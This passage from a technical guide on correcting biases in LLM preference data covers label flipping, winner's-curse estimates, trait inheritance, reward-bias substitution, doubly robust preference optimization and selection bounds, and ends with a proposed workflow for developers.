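Rater error is not the main explanation. When Gao, Li and colleagues reversed the labels of the most surprising 40% of pairs, performance didn't improve. Reversing labels should help only if most of them are wrong, so a large minority could still be wrong. Larger models could also use more of the surprising pairs. The best share of the data to keep was 64% for a 3B model and 81% for a 14B model, which suggests some surprising wins reflect real differences that small models can't learn.

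These results are for DPO, and a surprising winner may still be a good demonstration for SFT. A developer should therefore first run the regression on −ln P, which estimates when the loser would have been the better choice.

### Correcting the estimate of a winner

Statisticians have developed several methods for estimating how good a selected option really is. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2019) starts with a trial of two treatments, after which a policymaker adopts the one with the better average result. Suppose each result equals the treatment's true value plus a normal error. If treatment 1 wins, its result must be above treatment 2's, so its distribution is a normal curve cut off below treatment 2's result. The paper's estimate of treatment 1's true value is the value that would make the observed result the median of this truncated curve.

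Suppose the winner scored 2 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1. The corrected estimate then depends on the loser's score:

| Loser's score | Corrected estimate for the winner |
|---|---|
| −1 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1.7 |
| 1.8 | −1.3 |

A clear win needs almost no correction, but after a narrow win the corrected estimate can be extreme. Andrews and colleagues therefore also offer a hybrid method, which limits the correction by combining it with an interval that is valid for all the options at once. The hybrid is correct on average over the options that might have won, but not separately for each one. In data from an experiment on charitable giving, the corrections were large enough to put the estimates for the best treatment below the entire conventional confidence interval.

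Later methods also aim for shorter intervals. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) focuses on the options close to the top, and its intervals approach the ordinary ones when the winner is far ahead. In *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026) add some randomness to the selection, which makes the effect of selection easier to correct. They apply the method to the top models on a leaderboard, among other cases.

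None of these methods improves the chosen text. If a developer corrects a winner's score from 8 to 6.5, the demonstration still contains the same words. Andrews and colleagues state that they take the selection rule as given and evaluate its choice. In simulations by Berman and colleagues, picking the option with the highest uncorrected average gave the least regret when the options truly differed, because it used all the data to make the choice. *Cross-fitting* gave better estimates when the options were similar. It selects on one part of the data, estimates on another, and then swaps them.

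These corrections are therefore more useful for comparing generators, filters or trained models than for choosing individual demonstrations. A developer who tries ten filters and keeps the best can use the corrections to report how much that filter is likely to help.

### Reducing inherited traits

Using several generators lets raters reject a trait that one generator always shows. If generator A always shows the trait, generator B never does, and each writes one answer per pair, the proportion of winning answers with the trait equals A's win rate. That is 50% if the generators are equally good, but 80% if A wins 80% of the time for other reasons. A trait that both generators always show will still appear in every winning answer.

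Matching pairs on a trait stops raters from selecting for it. After drawing one answer, the developer keeps drawing until a second answer matches it, so that both have the trait or both lack it. This takes two more draws on average, however rare the trait is. In the running example, the trait would stay at 5% among winners instead of rising to 5.95%. Matching helps little with one round of SFT, but more with DPO or many rounds.

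A filter can remove the inherited part as well, as OpenAI's did with creature words. Removing every preferred output that has a given trait discards little data if the trait appears in 5.95% of them, but would leave almost none if it appears in 95%. A filter also needs a definition of the trait, and a crude one would have made OpenAI's filter remove legitimate mentions of frogs.

Keeping the rejected answers and training with a pairwise loss cancels most traits that don't affect the choice, and can help even when the preferred answers are weak. With more than two candidates, the developer must also choose which rejected answer to use. *Reward Learning from Best-of-$N$ Preference Data* (2026) describes two common methods, which pair the best answer with either a random other answer or the worst one. With the random method, raters only have to identify the best answer.

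Pairing the best answer with the worst, rather than with a random other answer, also widens differences in traits such as length. Suppose a rater's impression correlates with length at 0.31, and lengths have a standard deviation of 100 words. With four candidates, the best answer is on average 43 words longer than a random other answer and 64 words longer than the worst. The gap in quality grows by the same proportion, so pairing with the worst doesn't make the training signal less dependent on length.

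### When fixing one bias increases another

Traits often occur together, so a correction for one can increase another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by reinforcement learning, with and without a penalty for long answers. The strongest penalty shortened the average answer from 204 to 170 tokens. The model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU didn't change. Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the changes.

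A likely reason is that a model can shorten its answers by leaving out caveats, and reward models tend to favor confident answers. Some of the lost accuracy may also come from the model having less room to work out an answer. A developer who discards long preferred answers could cause a similar problem by keeping the ones with the fewest caveats.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated on a fixed set of answers, as in an ordinary benchmark, can always distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias or goes too far, even if the true quality of every answer is known. Whether a correction succeeds depends on which answers the corrected reward model later favors, and these may be unlike the ones in the test. They recommend using the corrected reward model for best-of-n or reinforcement learning with at least two different starting models, and measuring at least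 length, confidence and flattery in the results. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with enough evidence to rule out a shift in the bias.

*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tries to correct several biases at once. The method finds directions in a reward model's internal representation that correspond to seven traits, including length, confidence and flattery. For each new dataset, it reduces the influence of up to four of these traits by editing the model's final layer. In the best-of-n test, the original and edited versions of a Mistral-7B reward model chose from the same answers, and Claude Sonnet 5 graded their choices.

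| Generator | n | Quality out of 10, original → edited | Too wordy, original → edited | Average words, original → edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 16 | 4.84 → 4.97 | 65% → 55% | 246 → 221 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64 | 4.82 → 4.85 | 64% → 55% | 253 → 220 |
| Qwen3-4B | 256 | 4.96 → 4.97 | 65% → 59% | 265 → 228 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 16 | 4.16 → 4.39 | 70% → 57% | 263 → 225 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64 | 4.54 → 4.58 | 72% → 57% | 263 → 218 |
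| Llama-3.2-3B | 256 | 4.43 → 4.49 | 74% → 62% | 267 → 225 |

The edited reward model chose shorter answers without lowering quality, but more than half of its choices were still too wordy. The results also don't cover confidence, which increased in the experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, so they don't rule out a similar increase here.

On three benchmarks of biased comparisons, the edits raised the average accuracy of five reward models by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points. Fine-tuning the models on pairs built to differ in a single trait raised it by only 2.0, 4.2 and 3.5 points.

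### Doubly robust preference optimization

A *doubly robust* method uses two models and, with enough data, gives the right estimate if either one is correct. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) apply this to preference training in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*. They estimate how often a new model's answers would be preferred to the generator's, then train the new model to raise that estimate, with a penalty for diverging from the generator.

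One of the two models predicts which answer a rater will prefer. The other estimates how likely the generator was to write each answer. The win rate estimate is

D + ½ · E[(w(y₁) − w(y₂)) · (z − g)]

D is the win rate according to the preference model alone. In the correction term, w(y) is the new model's probability of writing y divided by the generator's estimated probability of writing it, z is 1 if the first answer won and 0 if it lost, and g is the predicted chance of a win. If the preference model is right, z − g averages zero and the correction disappears. If the generator's probabilities are right, the weighted correction cancels the preference model's errors.

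For example, suppose a generator writes good answers 20% of the time, a good answer beats a bad one 75% of the time, and the new model writes only good answers. Its true win rate is 70%. A preference model that always predicts 50% gives D = 50%, but the correction adds the missing 20 points if the generator probabilities are right. If the developer wrongly believes the generator writes good answers 40% of the time, the correction adds only 10 points. With a correct preference model, the estimate is 70% despite that mistake.

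When the generator model and the preference model are both slightly wrong, the bias depends on the product of their errors, so it can be small. On summaries of Reddit posts, Xu, Ye and colleagues used a generator model they knew was inaccurate. Their method beat seven variants of DPO in 57.5% to 98.5% of comparisons, with GPT-4o as the judge. On the HH dialogue data, the version that used a Bradley-Terry preference model performed about as well as DPO.

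The method assumes that both answers are independent draws from one generator. If several models wrote the answers, the developer has to estimate their combined probabilities, for example by SFT on all the answers. The method also assumes *coverage*, meaning that the new model can't be vastly more likely than the generator to write any answer, so it can't learn to write answers that the generator never writes. The method doesn't correct a rater's bias either, because it treats the rater's choices as the truth.

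### Bounds when the assumptions are weak

Sometimes a single estimate requires an assumption that nobody can check. In such cases, the economist Charles Manski's approach is to report every value consistent with the data. Suppose experts try to grade 1,000 winning answers. They accept 810, reject 90 and can't judge the other 100 because they lack the specialist knowledge. The acceptable share is then between 81% and 91%, depending on how many of those 100 are acceptable. The usual estimate, 810 out of 900 or 90%, is correct only if the ungraded answers are as good as the graded ones. If the developer assumes only that they are no better, the range is 81% to 90%.

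Lee (2009), in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, developed narrower bounds for randomized experiments in which the treatment affects whose outcomes are observed. Lee studied Job Corps, a US job training program. Training may help people find work, so the trained and untrained people who have wages to compare aren't similar groups. The method requires no exclusion restriction, but it assumes that the treatment affects selection in only one direction, either moving people into the sample or moving them out.

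A developer could use Lee's method to test a new instruction for a generator. Suppose the developer assigns prompts to the old or new instruction at random and scores only the answers that pass a filter. With the old instruction, half pass and their average score is 6. With the new one, 60% pass and their scores are spread equally over 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, averaging 6.5. If every prompt that passes with the old instruction would also pass with the new one, a sixth of the new passing answers come from prompts that would have failed with the old one.

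The developer doesn't know which answers these are, so Lee's method uses the two extreme cases. Removing the highest sixth leaves an average of 6, and removing the lowest sixth leaves an average of 7. For prompts that would pass either way, the new instruction therefore improves the average score by between 0 and 1 point, ignoring sampling error. A simple comparison would give 0.5.

Even these bounds can mislead if the treatment changes how outcomes arise. *Horowitz-Manski-Lee Bounds with Multilayered Sample Selection* (Kroft, Mourifié and Vayalinkal, 2024) shows that Lee's bounds on wages combine higher pay within a firm with moves to better-paying firms. Similarly, if answers to the new instruction go to lenient raters more often, the bounds would include the raters' leniency.

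### An order of use

No published study has tested these corrections as a sequence, so the following order is a proposal. Suppose a developer has a file of 10,000 preferred outputs but none of the rejected ones.

1. Independent raters grade 400 random winners, along with the answers that the model to be trained gives to the same prompts. Suppose 15% of the winners are unacceptable, but the winners are better than the model's answers on average, so SFT is worth trying.
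2. The developer uses these grades to set a cutoff for a separate scoring model, then screens the whole file. If the cutoff rejects 80% of unacceptable winners and 10% of acceptable ones, it removes 1,200 bad answers and 850 good ones.
3. Experts review the 2,050 rejected answers, restore the 850 good ones and edit or rewrite the rest. The file still covers all 10,000 prompts, and about 3% of its answers are unacceptable instead of 15%.
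4. The developer compares traits in the file with expert answers to a random sample of the prompts, and edits or filters out the harmful ones.
5. The developer trains one model on the original file and one on the corrected file. Independent raters compare them, and the developer also checks length, confidence and flattery for unintended changes.

If the generator is still available, raters can also compare the winners with new answers from it, which provides losers for a pairwise loss.

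A developer who kept all 10,000 pairs has more options.

1. Independent raters grade both answers in 400 random pairs. The developer trains a reward model on half of the pairs to predict the other half, then swaps the halves, and runs the regression on −ln P.
2. Suppose the regression suggests that winners with less than a 31% predicted chance were usually worse than their rivals, and there are 1,000 of them. Three new raters judge each of these pairs again, which takes 3,000 judgements instead of 30,000 for the whole file. Where most of them prefer the loser, the developer swaps the labels.
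3. The developer screens the winners as before. When both answers are unacceptable, an expert writes a demonstration. The original pair can still be used for DPO if one answer is clearly better.
4. If the winners are better than the model's own answers, the developer starts with SFT. If not, DPO is the safer choice. Before DPO, the developer matches pairs on any irrelevant trait that raters like.
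5. If the developer trains several versions, all the available judgements go into choosing the best one. New prompts and independent raters then show how good it is. If new data is too expensive, the hybrid method of Andrews and colleagues can correct the winning version's score.
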